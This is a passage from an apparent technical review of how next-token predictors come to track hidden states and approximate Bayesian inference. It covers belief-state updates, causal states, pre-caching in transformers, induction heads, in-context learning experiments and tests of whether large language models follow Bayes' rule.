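Shai and colleagues illustrate a further requirement with a source that endlessly repeats three steps, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point sees a string such as 0110100100 and has to work out which step comes next.

After the context "01", the next step must be the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", the 0 may have been the random bit, in which case another 0 comes next, or the fixed 0, in which case a 1 comes next. These two cases are equally probable, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely. A predictor that only had to predict one token could treat the two contexts the same.

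Suppose the next token is 0. The token after "010" is certain to be 0, and the token after "100" is certain to be 1. A predictor that had merged "01" and "10" and kept no other information would have to give 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss on that token would be one bit, when it could have been zero.

The belief state contains the missing information. Let $\eta_i$ be the probability that the source is in hidden state $i$, given the context so far. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. The probability that the source emits $x$ and ends up in state $j$ is then $\sum_i \eta_i T^{(x)}_{ij}$. Once $x$ has occurred, Bayes' rule divides this by the total probability of $x$:

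$$\eta'_j = \frac{\sum_i \eta_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_i \eta_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

The denominator is also the probability predicted for $x$ just before it occurred, so the same calculation gives both the prediction and the new belief. In the two-coin example, the hidden state never changes, and the formula reduces to multiplying or dividing the odds by four.

For the repeating source, the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each step. Applying the update gives:

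| Context | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three rows of the table show the same next-token distribution but different beliefs. The table lists every belief state that can arise. The source needs three states to generate the text, but an observer needs seven to predict it from the first token, because the observer must also represent uncertainty about which state the source is in. That uncertainty ends here after at most three tokens, but in other sources it never ends, and the number of possible belief states is infinite.

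### Which pasts must a predictor distinguish?

The belief state depends on a particular description of the source, with its own list of hidden states. In 1989, Crutchfield and Young introduced an approach that doesn't need such a description. They grouped two pasts together if every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after either one, and called each group a causal state. "01" and "10" belong to different groups because they differ in what can come two tokens later.

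Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that causal states predict the future as well as the complete past does. Any other set of states that predicts equally well may draw extra distinctions but cannot merge two causal states, except for pasts with probability zero. Causal states therefore need the least memory, and no essentially different set of states predicts as well with so little. These results apply to predicting futures of all lengths. Fewer distinctions may be enough to predict a limited stretch ahead.

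Why should a next-token predictor have to do the hardest job? Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, state the condition. Suppose a predictor keeps a state $S_t$ that is sufficient for the best possible prediction of the next token. Suppose also that it calculates its next state from the old state and the new token alone, so that $S_{t+1} = \tau(S_t, x_{t+1})$. Then, for the next two tokens,

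$$P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2} \mid \text{past}) = P(x_{t+1} \mid S_t)\;P\bigl(x_{t+2} \mid \tau(S_t, x_{t+1})\bigr)$$

The right-hand side depends on the past only through $S_t$. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of tokens, so $S_t$ contains everything in the past that is relevant to the whole future. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) extends the theorem from discrete symbols to continuous measurements.

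Both conditions are necessary. A state that recorded only the current next-token distribution would merge "01" with "10", so no rule could calculate the correct next state. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) makes the same distinction between a state that is enough to predict a fixed number of future tokens and one that an observer can keep updating.

A predictor can need very little memory even when the next token depends on tokens far back in the sequence. Shalizi and Shalizi describe a source that emits As and Bs, where every run of Bs between two As has an even length. After an even number of Bs, the next token is equally likely to be A or B. After an odd number, it is certainly B. A rule that reads only a fixed number of recent tokens fails when the current run is longer than that number. But once a predictor has seen an A, it needs to remember only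 one bit, whether the number of Bs since the last A is even or odd.

Their algorithm finds such states from tokens alone. It begins with one state and adds another whenever a statistical test shows that some pasts have different next-token probabilities. It then splits states further until each state and new token together determine the next state. With enough data, it recovered the two states of the source with even runs. This kind of hidden structure can therefore be learned without labels, at least when there are few states.

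### How the loss on one token shapes earlier positions

A transformer does not have to summarise the past in a single state, because attention at every position can read from all earlier positions. Each term of the loss also scores only one prediction. So it is not obvious why the network would compute anything at position 2 that does not help predict token 3.

Part of the explanation lies in how training assigns credit. Let $h_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after some layer, and let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Later positions read from $h_i$ through attention, so $h_i$ affects their losses too:

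$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial h_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial h_i}$$

The gradient on the left measures how the total loss would respond to small changes in $h_i$, and training uses it to adjust the weights that produced $h_i$. The sum on the right pushes the network to put into $h_i$ whatever would help later predictions. In the repeating source, the $L_2$ term does not push the network to represent "01" and "10" differently, but the $L_3$ term does if position 3 gets its information from position 2.

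Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways in which information useful for later tokens can arise. With pre-caching, the network computes features that don't help the current prediction but are useful later. With breadcrumbs, the features that are best for the current prediction also happen to help later ones. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models, which can still read from earlier positions, but whose training never adjusts the computation at those positions to improve later predictions.

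The first experiment used a synthetic task that rewards pre-caching. The input at each position is a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$, the correct output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is $x_n$ itself. A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at each position in the first layer and adding ten stored values in the second. Without pre-caching, the second layer would have to compute ten sines at once from the raw numbers.

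The normally trained models solved the task, and linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, where it was useless for the current output. The myopic models did hardly better than always answering zero, which has a loss of 1.26. At $p = 0.3$, the myopic loss was 1.03 and the normal loss was 0.003. Even at $p = 0.01$, when about 90% of the stored sines never contribute to any output, the normal loss was 0.096 and the myopic loss was 1.10.

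The result was weaker for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model (124 million parameters) on passages of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got most of the benefit of context. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the difference between normal and myopic training grew with model size. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, but pre-caching matters more in larger ones.

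Even with gradients blocked between positions, a transformer can learn to compute a feature where it isn't useful, because it uses the same weights at every position. If training creates a circuit that computes a feature at position 15, where it is useful, the same weights may also compute it at position 5, where it isn't. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They split the full gradient exactly into a direct part, which passes through $h_i$ to the next-token loss, a pre-cached part, which passes through $h_i$ to later losses, and a shared part, which doesn't pass through $h_i$.

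To test the split, Rofin and colleagues used sequences of ten random tokens followed by ten that depend on a property of the first ten. In one version, each later token is the most common token in the first ten. In another, it is the token that most often followed "A", so the network must first mark the positions that come after an "A" and then use those marks. These features don't help predict the random part. The researchers blocked pre-caching with myopic training, and blocked sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. With both blocked, probes found the features much less reliably in the random part, and removing either block made the probes more reliable. Myopic models could not learn the version with "A", reaching about 76% accuracy, while normally trained models reached 99% or more.

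The same analysis helps explain why probes of transformers trained on moves in the board game Othello recover the state of some squares more accurately than others. Rofin and colleagues divided the occupied squares by whether flipping the piece there would change the set of legal next moves. Squares that mattered for the next move were represented more clearly. For the remaining squares, the direct part of the gradient had no detectable effect, but the pre-cached and shared parts both helped create the representation, as expected if those squares matter only for later moves. However, the experiment used a single training run, and the strength of each part varied considerably during the game.

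They also trained tiny models on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than Wu and colleagues had found with a bigger model. The two experiments used different texts and amounts of training, so the effect evidently depends on more than model size. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in normal and myopic models. The only feature that relied heavily on pre-caching was a passage's position in the original story.

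None of this amounts to planning whole sentences. In Gemma 2, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues removed thousands of features one at a time and measured how each removal affected the next prediction and later ones. Features that mostly affected later predictions were often related to program code, such as one for class and method definitions. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to several positions ahead from the current activations. The map relied less on features with delayed effects than on those with immediate effects. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, in which features that help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. Because they could not retrain Gemma, they studied only the finished model, and their results only suggest how its features arose. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025)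 found that activations mostly carried information about the next few tokens, but reached further ahead in tasks that required it.

### From the best predictor to a real network

As Agarwal and colleagues note, the proof holds for any architecture, so it cannot show whether a particular one can represent or learn the best predictor. Shai and colleagues expect exact belief states for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. If so, a network could store them only in compressed form.

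The pressure to infer a hidden variable is also proportional to how much the inference lowers the average loss. If a distinction saves one bit once in every 10,000 tokens, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 bits per token. A network of limited size may do better by learning something more common, even if the rare distinction is essential to a correct picture of the source. A later section describes networks that predict almost perfectly without consistently tracking the underlying state. Neither the loss nor the theorems about causal states constrain predictions in contexts that the source never produces. For example, an ideal predictor of ordinary chess games could give any probabilities after an illegal sequence of moves.

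The best predictor also doesn't have to find the actual causes of the text. A machine without any coins could count the heads and tails it has written so far and use the formula with $4^d$ to choose which to write next. It would produce exactly the same distribution of texts as the person with two coins, so nobody could tell from any amount of text whether there was ever a coin. The best predictor is the same for both sources, and it keeps track of $d$.

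More generally, Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi note that observations alone usually cannot identify hidden states. Observations can, however, distinguish pasts that lead to different futures. For this reason Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prefer the name "predictive states", and Shalizi and Shalizi had earlier cautioned that causal states may not be causes in the stronger sense. A reviewer's mood is a natural description of something that changes the rest of the review, but a predictor could use any other description that separates the same contexts. It cannot infer facts about the reviewer that never affect the text.

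Researchers testing a real network must first check that its predictions match the posterior predictive distribution. Agarwal and colleagues warn that matching the distribution's entropy is not enough, since a model that gave heads a probability of 0.32 after one head would have the same entropy as one that correctly gave it 0.68. Even a perfect match would not show how the network computes its predictions, since a lookup table could give the same probabilities.

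The theorem about updating applies directly to networks that read one token at a time and keep only a running state. A transformer reading "100" can instead look back at all three tokens and work out the answer afresh. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that a transformer's activations at each position contain everything relevant to the future. They cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts a source emitting two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It predicts this source optimally, but no linear map recovers the belief states from its activations. Optimal prediction therefore does not require a network to store its beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read, although transformers trained on the same source did so.

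## How attention gathers evidence, and how close the result comes to Bayes' rule

A transformer can use earlier tokens for every prediction, so attention has to select the ones that serve as evidence. Experiments with networks trained on artificial sources show how it does this and how close the resulting probabilities come to the exact posterior predictive.

### Induction heads

After the text "Ms Okafor arrived late. The chair greeted Ms", the next token is probably "Okafor" (treating the name as one token). A model can predict this even if the name never followed "Ms" in training, and two attention heads in different layers are enough to do it. In the earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream, so the vector at "Okafor" records that "Ms" came before it. In the later layer, the query at the last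 position matches keys that record a preceding "Ms", so the second head gives most of its attention weight to the position of "Okafor", copies that token and raises its logit. Researchers call this second head an induction head.

The circuit needs two layers because the key at "Okafor" must describe the previous token, and only an earlier attention layer can have put that information there. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) reviews the research on such circuits, which Elhage and colleagues identified in 2021. Olsson and colleagues (2022) connected the circuits' formation to a sharp change during training in how much a network's predictions benefit from context. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only networks and correlational for larger models.

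Copying a single earlier continuation works badly when a token has had several different ones. Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, with new transition probabilities for every sequence. During training, the networks first gave all tokens equal probability, then used the overall frequency of each token in the context, and finally used counts of what had followed the current token. This last method relies on statistical induction heads, which spread their attention over every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token.

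The sequence ABACABBA ends in A, and the tokens after the earlier As were B, C and B. A statistical induction head gives these three positions equal weight, so the average of their values represents frequencies of 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C.

### From counts to a forecast

This average is a poor forecast on its own, since it rules out a second A after only three observations. If all sets of transition probabilities were equally likely before the sequence began, Bayes' rule adds one to every count:

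$$P(b \mid \text{context}) = \frac{m_a(b) + 1}{\sum_c m_a(c) + V}$$

Here $a$ is the current token, $m_a(b)$ is the number of times $b$ has followed it, and $V$ is the number of different tokens. In the example, B gets 1/2, C gets 1/3 and A gets 1/6. After 300 observations in the same proportions, A would get 1/303. The network therefore needs the number of matches as well as the average. Feder and Urbanke note that the network can recover this number from the attention weight on the first token of the sequence. If a head gives that token the same score as each match, its weight is 1/4 with three matches and 1/301 with 300.

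The counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary that retains everything in the context that is relevant to the forecast. For all their sources, Feder and Urbanke write the ideal forecast as

$$Q(b \mid x) = F(S(x))_b$$

where $S$ summarises the context $x$ and $F$ turns the summary into probabilities. They suggest that attention selects the relevant positions and accumulates $S$, while the feed-forward layers learn $F$.

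The right $F$ depends on the prior. Suppose a coin has landed heads 60 times and tails 40 times. If every bias was equally likely initially, the probability of another head is 61/102, or about 0.60. If the coin must be one of the two described earlier, with biases of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability is almost exactly 0.80. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on each prior and tested both networks on sequences from the two coins. Over 256 predictions, the network trained on the two-coin prior had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other network's. The exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors differed by 2.290 bits.

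A network can also compute the right summary but convert it into a poor prediction. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, splits the excess log loss into a part due to information the representation has lost and a part due to errors in the final stage, which converts the representation into a prediction.

In a deep network, the information one layer gathers can determine what the next layer gathers. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) analyses this possibility in transformers with a simplified form of attention. Attention pools a limited number of statistics in each layer, intermediate feed-forward layers determine which ones it pools next, and the final feed-forward layer produces the prediction. The paper compares one layer with several layers that pool the same total number of statistics.

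The test problem is linear regression, where the hidden variable is a list of coefficients. If the prior over the coefficients is Gaussian (bell-shaped), extra layers don't help. The uncertainty left after a measurement doesn't depend on its outcome, so the network can fix all its measurements in advance. Several layers do better if the prior has a tree structure, because each measurement then determines which branch to examine next. Trained networks matched these predictions.

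### In-context learning as inference about a source

In-context learning is a change in a model's predictions caused by the context, without any change to the weights. A context that begins "2 → 4, 3 →" is compatible with doubling, squaring and adding two, so a good forecast divides its probability among 6, 9 and 5. If the next token is 6, only doubling still fits, and the forecast for the next example should favor it.

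Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning in language models is a form of Bayesian inference. They modelled pretraining text as a mixture produced by many hidden concepts, and treated the prompt as evidence about which concept applies. In their account, the model learns a prior over concepts during pretraining and uses the prompt to update it to a posterior. Their proofs hold in the limit of long prompts, for an idealised source built from hidden Markov models, which move at random between unseen states and emit a token at each step.

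The proof in the previous section does not show whether trained networks come close to this ideal, so the proposal must be tested on sources with known posteriors.

### Tasks with known posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues built tasks with posteriors they could calculate and far too many possibilities to memorise. In one, every sequence uses a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, known as a bijection. The network reads some of the pairs and predicts the output for an input it has not yet seen. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible pairings. At the $k$th prediction, $k-1$ outputs are already taken and the others are equally likely, so the entropy of the correct forecast is

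$$H(k) = \log_2(V - k + 1)$$

with $V = 20$. The entropy falls from 4.32 bits at the first prediction to 1 bit at the nineteenth. The first revealed pair lowers it by 0.07 bits and the last by 0.58. (The paper describes each drop as one bit, which contradicts its own formula.)

A second task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence begins with a new model's probabilities, followed by symbols that the model emitted. Finding the correct answer requires repeating the belief update from the previous section at every symbol.

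Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters came very close to the exact answers. On the bijection task, the entropy of their predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. As a stricter test, Agarwal and colleagues measured the divergence between the full predicted and correct distributions. It was 0.00082 nats for new inputs in the bijection task and 0.00011 nats for the hidden Markov models (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

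The second network was trained on sequences of 20 symbols and then tested on longer ones. Its average entropy error was 0.000075 bits at 20 symbols, 0.0125 bits at 30 and 0.029 bits at 50. A variant without attention in the top two layers did almost as well at 20 symbols (0.0016 bits), but its error rose to 1.79 bits at 50. Attention in those layers thus contributed little at the training length, but the network needed it to keep updating correctly on longer sequences.

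Two inconsistencies in the paper make the results on hidden Markov models harder to interpret. In the theoretical part, the network predicts the next symbol, but in the description of the experiment, the target is the current hidden state. If training used the hidden states as labels, the result shows that a transformer can compute beliefs, but not that next-token prediction is enough to teach it to. The paper also reports that matching the correct forecast would require moving 0.018 of the probability on average, but by Pinsker's inequality, the divergence it reports would allow at most 0.0074. Either figure would still mean a close match.

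### Does Bayesian prediction require attention?

Agarwal and colleagues compared four architectures, including LSTMs, Mamba and MLPs. An LSTM is an older network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state. Mamba also keeps a running state, but how that state changes depends more on the input. The MLPs have only feed-forward layers and receive the whole context at once. An additional task tested associative recall, in which the context lists pairs of symbols and the network must later supply the partner of a given symbol.

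| Architecture | Bijections: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov models: entropy error (bits) | Associative recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

They generalize from these results, arguing that Bayesian prediction consists of accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating beliefs about something that changes, and retrieving stored items by their content. LSTMs can do only the first, Mamba can do the first two, and transformers can do all three and are the "minimal architecture" that can.

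The evidence doesn't support such a general claim. The transformer in the table has an error of 0.049 bits on hidden Markov models, about 650 times that of the transformer described above, even though they are almost the same size. Mamba's error lies between the two, so whether it beats the transformer depends on which transformer is used. If settings can change the result this much for one architecture, the LSTM's failure may also depend on its settings. Mamba's 97.8% on associative recall also doesn't justify saying that it can't retrieve.

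Nothing in principle prevents a recurrent network from handling hidden Markov models either, since the exact algorithm is itself recurrent and carries forward five probabilities and a description of the source. Feder and Urbanke cite experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) in which LSTMs and transformers reached the same loss as an ideal predictor on another family of sources. Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusions concern what each architecture achieved under standard training, and that better initialisation might narrow the gaps.

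### When other contexts carry evidence

In the sources that Edelman and colleagues used, only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of A help predict what comes after A. Feder and Urbanke studied sources in which observations about other tokens also help. They compared transformers with a predictor they call informed Bayes, which uses the correct family of sources and the correct prior but has to infer each sequence's parameters from its tokens, so its forecasts are the posterior predictive. They measured regret, the expected extra loss compared with a predictor that is given the parameters. Informed Bayes also has some regret because it has to infer the parameters from the context.

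In the product sources, each token stands for a pair of coordinates that change independently. If 64 tokens stand for 8 × 8 pairs, a predictor that uses this structure can learn two tables with 64 entries each instead of one with 4,096. In the shared-base sources, the next-token probabilities after each of the 64 tokens are variations on one common distribution, so seeing what follows one token helps predict what follows another. Small transformers came close to informed Bayes when the shared structure was visible in the tokens.

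The hardest case was a product source with 16 tokens, each standing for one of 2 × 8 pairs, where the assignment of tokens to pairs changed with every sequence. Informed Bayes sums over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments, which no network could do one by one. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the network instead counts what follows each token, compares these counts to find tokens that share a coordinate, and then pools the evidence. Each step depends on the one before, which would explain why the task takes several layers.

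After 1,024 tokens, the regrets in bits were:

| Predictor | Training sequences | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bayes, ignoring the pairs | – | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Informed Bayes | – | 0.038 | 0.038 |

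The two-layer networks did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 tokens as unrelated, even with four times as much training. The eight-layer networks nearly matched informed Bayes, but they were also wider, with 26 million parameters compared with half a million, so depth alone may not explain the improvement. The two four-layer runs also show how much can depend on random initialisation. The eight-layer networks fell furthest short of informed Bayes after 256 tokens, by 0.022 to 0.025 bits. At that point the evidence favours some assignments without singling one out, so the forecast depends most on averaging over them correctly.

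### Four predictions for new situations

A network could match informed Bayes on familiar sequences but behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out what informed Bayes would do in four more tests, and ran those tests on the trained transformers with their weights fixed.

They first scrambled the token labels of the 8 × 8 product source, so that the tokens no longer split into independent coordinates in the way the networks had learned. A Bayesian predictor whose prior excludes this possibility never recovers, however long the sequence is. For one setting, they calculated that its regret would approach 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the regret on the test sequences was 2.299 bits for informed Bayes and 2.309 bits for the transformer.

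Another test changed the source partway through a sequence by replacing the transition probabilities of one coordinate or both. In theory, replacing both should add exactly twice as much regret as replacing one. The predicted extra regret from replacing both was 0.345 bits at the end of the sequence, and the transformer's was 0.350. This is weaker evidence for Bayesian prediction than it looks because, as Feder and Urbanke note, any predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and in the same way would show the doubling.

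The third test used predictions made just after a token's first appearance, when the context contains no example of what follows it. In one shared-base setting, evidence from the other tokens made the transformer's predictions 0.793 bits better than a uniform distribution, compared with 0.799 bits for informed Bayes. In a control source whose tokens had no common preferences, the transformer's advantage was below 0.0005 bits.

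Finally, they measured how much the order of the tokens improved predictions. They compared a normally trained transformer with one trained on shuffled sequences, which can learn how frequent tokens are but not what tends to follow them. In one setting, using the order reduced the loss by 0.263 bits per prediction for the transformer and 0.262 for informed Bayes. When each token was independent of the one before, modeling the order slightly increased the loss for both.

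A network with an unrelated set of shortcuts seems unlikely to match all these figures. But Feder and Urbanke stress that agreement in loss doesn't establish that the network computes a posterior. Their largest network has 26 million parameters, and no source has more than 64 tokens.

The scrambled labels also show that a model that matches Bayes' rule makes the same mistakes as the rule when the prior is wrong. Feder and Urbanke expect language models to keep making similar mistakes on text unlike their training data, however long the prompt is, but they haven't tested this.

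### Counterfactual questions

Judea Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passively observed data can learn associations, but not what would happen after an intervention or what would have happened in different circumstances. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested this with artificial causal models. Each has four variables, related by

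$$X_j = U_j + w_{jj} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}X_i$$

where $U_j$ is random noise. There are ten weights, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ or 59,049 causal models.

Suppose that in one of them $X_2 = X_1 + U_2$, and we observe $X_1 = 1.0$ and $X_2 = 1.3$. The noise $U_2$ must have been 0.3. If someone had set $X_1$ to 2.0 on that occasion, $X_2$ would have been 2.3. We answer such questions by inferring the noise from what we observed, changing one variable and recalculating the rest.

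The training text contained two kinds of strings, each labeled with a four-letter code for its causal model. Data strings gave noisy values of the variables, often after an intervention. Inference strings gave questions like the one above, with correct answers. For 1,000 randomly chosen causal models, the training text included only data strings.

The network answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 models with an average error of 0.016, compared with 0.017 for the others. Always guessing the average answer would have given an error of about 2.2. The network cannot have memorised these answers, because they never appeared in its training text. As Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude, it must have combined causal structures learned from the data strings with an inference method learned on other models.

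They also trained linear probes to predict the weights $w_{ij}$ from the residual stream. Accuracy at the best layer ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the weight, compared with 33% for guessing. In one example, they altered the activations until the probe's output for $w_{12}$ changed from 0 to 1, and the network's answers changed to match those of the altered causal model. This is less convincing than the first result because they intervened in the third layer, where the probe for that weight was right only about 40% of the time.

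The experiment is evidence against the claim that training on prediction can never lead to causal inference. But the training text described interventions and included worked counterfactuals, so the experiment does not show that a network can extract causes from correlations alone. Butkus and Kriegeskorte make a similar point about human writing, which contains many accounts of what people did, what followed and what might have happened instead.

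### Recalling training tasks or learning a general rule

Agarwal and colleagues drew new parameters for every training sequence, as did Feder and Urbanke. If training reuses a limited set of tasks, a network can instead learn to identify which of them a sequence comes from. Feder and Urbanke report that Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on few linear regression tasks predicted as if the current task had to be one of those. With enough variety in training, networks predicted as if it could be any task from a continuous range.

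A network trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 does well on its training data by giving heads a probability of 0.80 after 60 heads and 40 tails. If the coin's bias is 0.6, that forecast is badly wrong, while the general rule's forecast of 0.60 is nearly perfect. Yet the general rule departs from Bayes' rule whenever the set of training tasks is finite, because the correct prior covers only those tasks. Raventós and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "non-Bayesian" in their title. Because the general rule is more useful on a new task, we don't always want a network to match the ideal predictor for its training data.

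One possible explanation is that a general rule uses less of a network's capacity than a long list of tasks. Feder and Urbanke argue that, among predictors that fit the training data equally well, transformers tend to learn those their architecture can represent simply.

### Do large language models follow Bayes' rule?

Pretrained language models have no known prior, but some consequences of Bayes' rule hold for any prior. If the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin, a Bayesian predictor must give the same forecast for the next observation as for any later one:

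$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

Statisticians call this the martingale property. Data sampled from a Bayesian predictor's own predictions may change its forecast, but the average change is zero. With the two coins from the previous section, the probability of heads after one head is 0.68. A second head, which has probability 0.68, raises the forecast for the third toss to 13/17, and a tail lowers it to 0.5. The average forecast is 0.68 × 13/17 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as before.

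Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave the models 50 outcomes from a biased coin and let them generate more. Most models passed when they generated 25 more outcomes, though GPT-4 often failed, and failures were more frequent with 100. On numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 failed clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical example in words. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than it should have.

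Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They give more weight to the shorter runs because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. They also suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 model.

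The test shows less than Falck and colleagues claim. They write that a model that fails it follows no "reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". But by the chain rule, any model's next-token probabilities define a single consistent distribution over whole sequences. Failing the test means that this distribution treats order as informative. A Bayesian who thought someone might swap the coin between tosses would fail too. Lists in ordinary text often have trends and patterns, so a model has reason to expect them. Feder and Urbanke similarly expect models to depart from Bayes' rule where the pretraining data were not fresh draws from one stable family of sources. A failure still matters in Falck and colleagues' own example, a clinical trial in which a company uses a language model to fill in the results of missing patients. The order of the patients is known to be irrelevant there, so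 the conclusion should not depend on it.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models fail to be exactly Bayesian and ask how much this costs. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q^g$ the model's forecast when the examples appear in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its forecasts over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q^g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

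so the model's extra loss consists of the error in its average forecast plus a cost $J$ for its sensitivity to order. After 256 outcomes from a biased coin, the total extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. On MMLU, averaging over 16 orders of the example questions lowered the smaller model's loss by only 0.0023 nats. The cost isn't always so small. When the model had to answer questions from several pieces of evidence, averaging over their order saved about 0.10 nats per token.

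The figures for 256 outcomes are less impressive than they seem, because by then the Bayesian forecast is almost the same as the observed frequency. Short contexts separate the two more clearly. With four observations of a variable that has four possible values, the average forecast of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.116 bits from the Bayesian one, but 0.76 bits closer to it than to the raw frequencies, which give no probability to values that have not yet appeared. So the model reserves probability for unseen values roughly as Bayes' rule would, but much less exactly than the small networks trained on a single task.

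Much of the sensitivity to order comes from the way a transformer encodes position. When Chlon and colleagues changed the position numbers so that every example appeared to be in the same place, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, though the loss rose slightly. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) shows that removing position information entirely would not guarantee Bayesian forecasts. For example, a rule that gives heads a probability of 0.9 after an even number of tosses and 0.5 after an odd number ignores order but violates the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies this property to a sequence of answers that a language model generates to one question, without assuming that order is irrelevant.

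Chlon and colleagues also looked for sufficient statistics inside the pretrained models. A linear probe on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B recovered a binary sequence's length and its number of ones almost perfectly. They then ran the model on two sequences with different counts and copied a small learned part of the activations from the first run into the second. In one late layer, this moved the difference between the logits for 0 and 1 about 88% of the way to its value in the first run. Copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

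## How beliefs about hidden states are arranged in the activations

A transformer can make nearly ideal predictions without storing a posterior in any form we would recognise. To check whether it stores one, researchers calculate the belief states an ideal observer would have, treat them as points in space, and look for the same arrangement in the activations.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

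A belief over three hidden states consists of three probabilities that sum to one. Two of them determine the third, so we can draw the belief as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, the centre stands for equal probabilities, and the distance from an edge is proportional to the probability of the state at the opposite corner. With two states the figure is a line segment, and with four it is a tetrahedron. These shapes are called simplices.

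In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on Mess3, a source with three hidden states. At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each, and then emits a token. Each state has its own most likely token, A, B or C, which it emits with probability 0.85. It emits each of the other two with probability 0.075.

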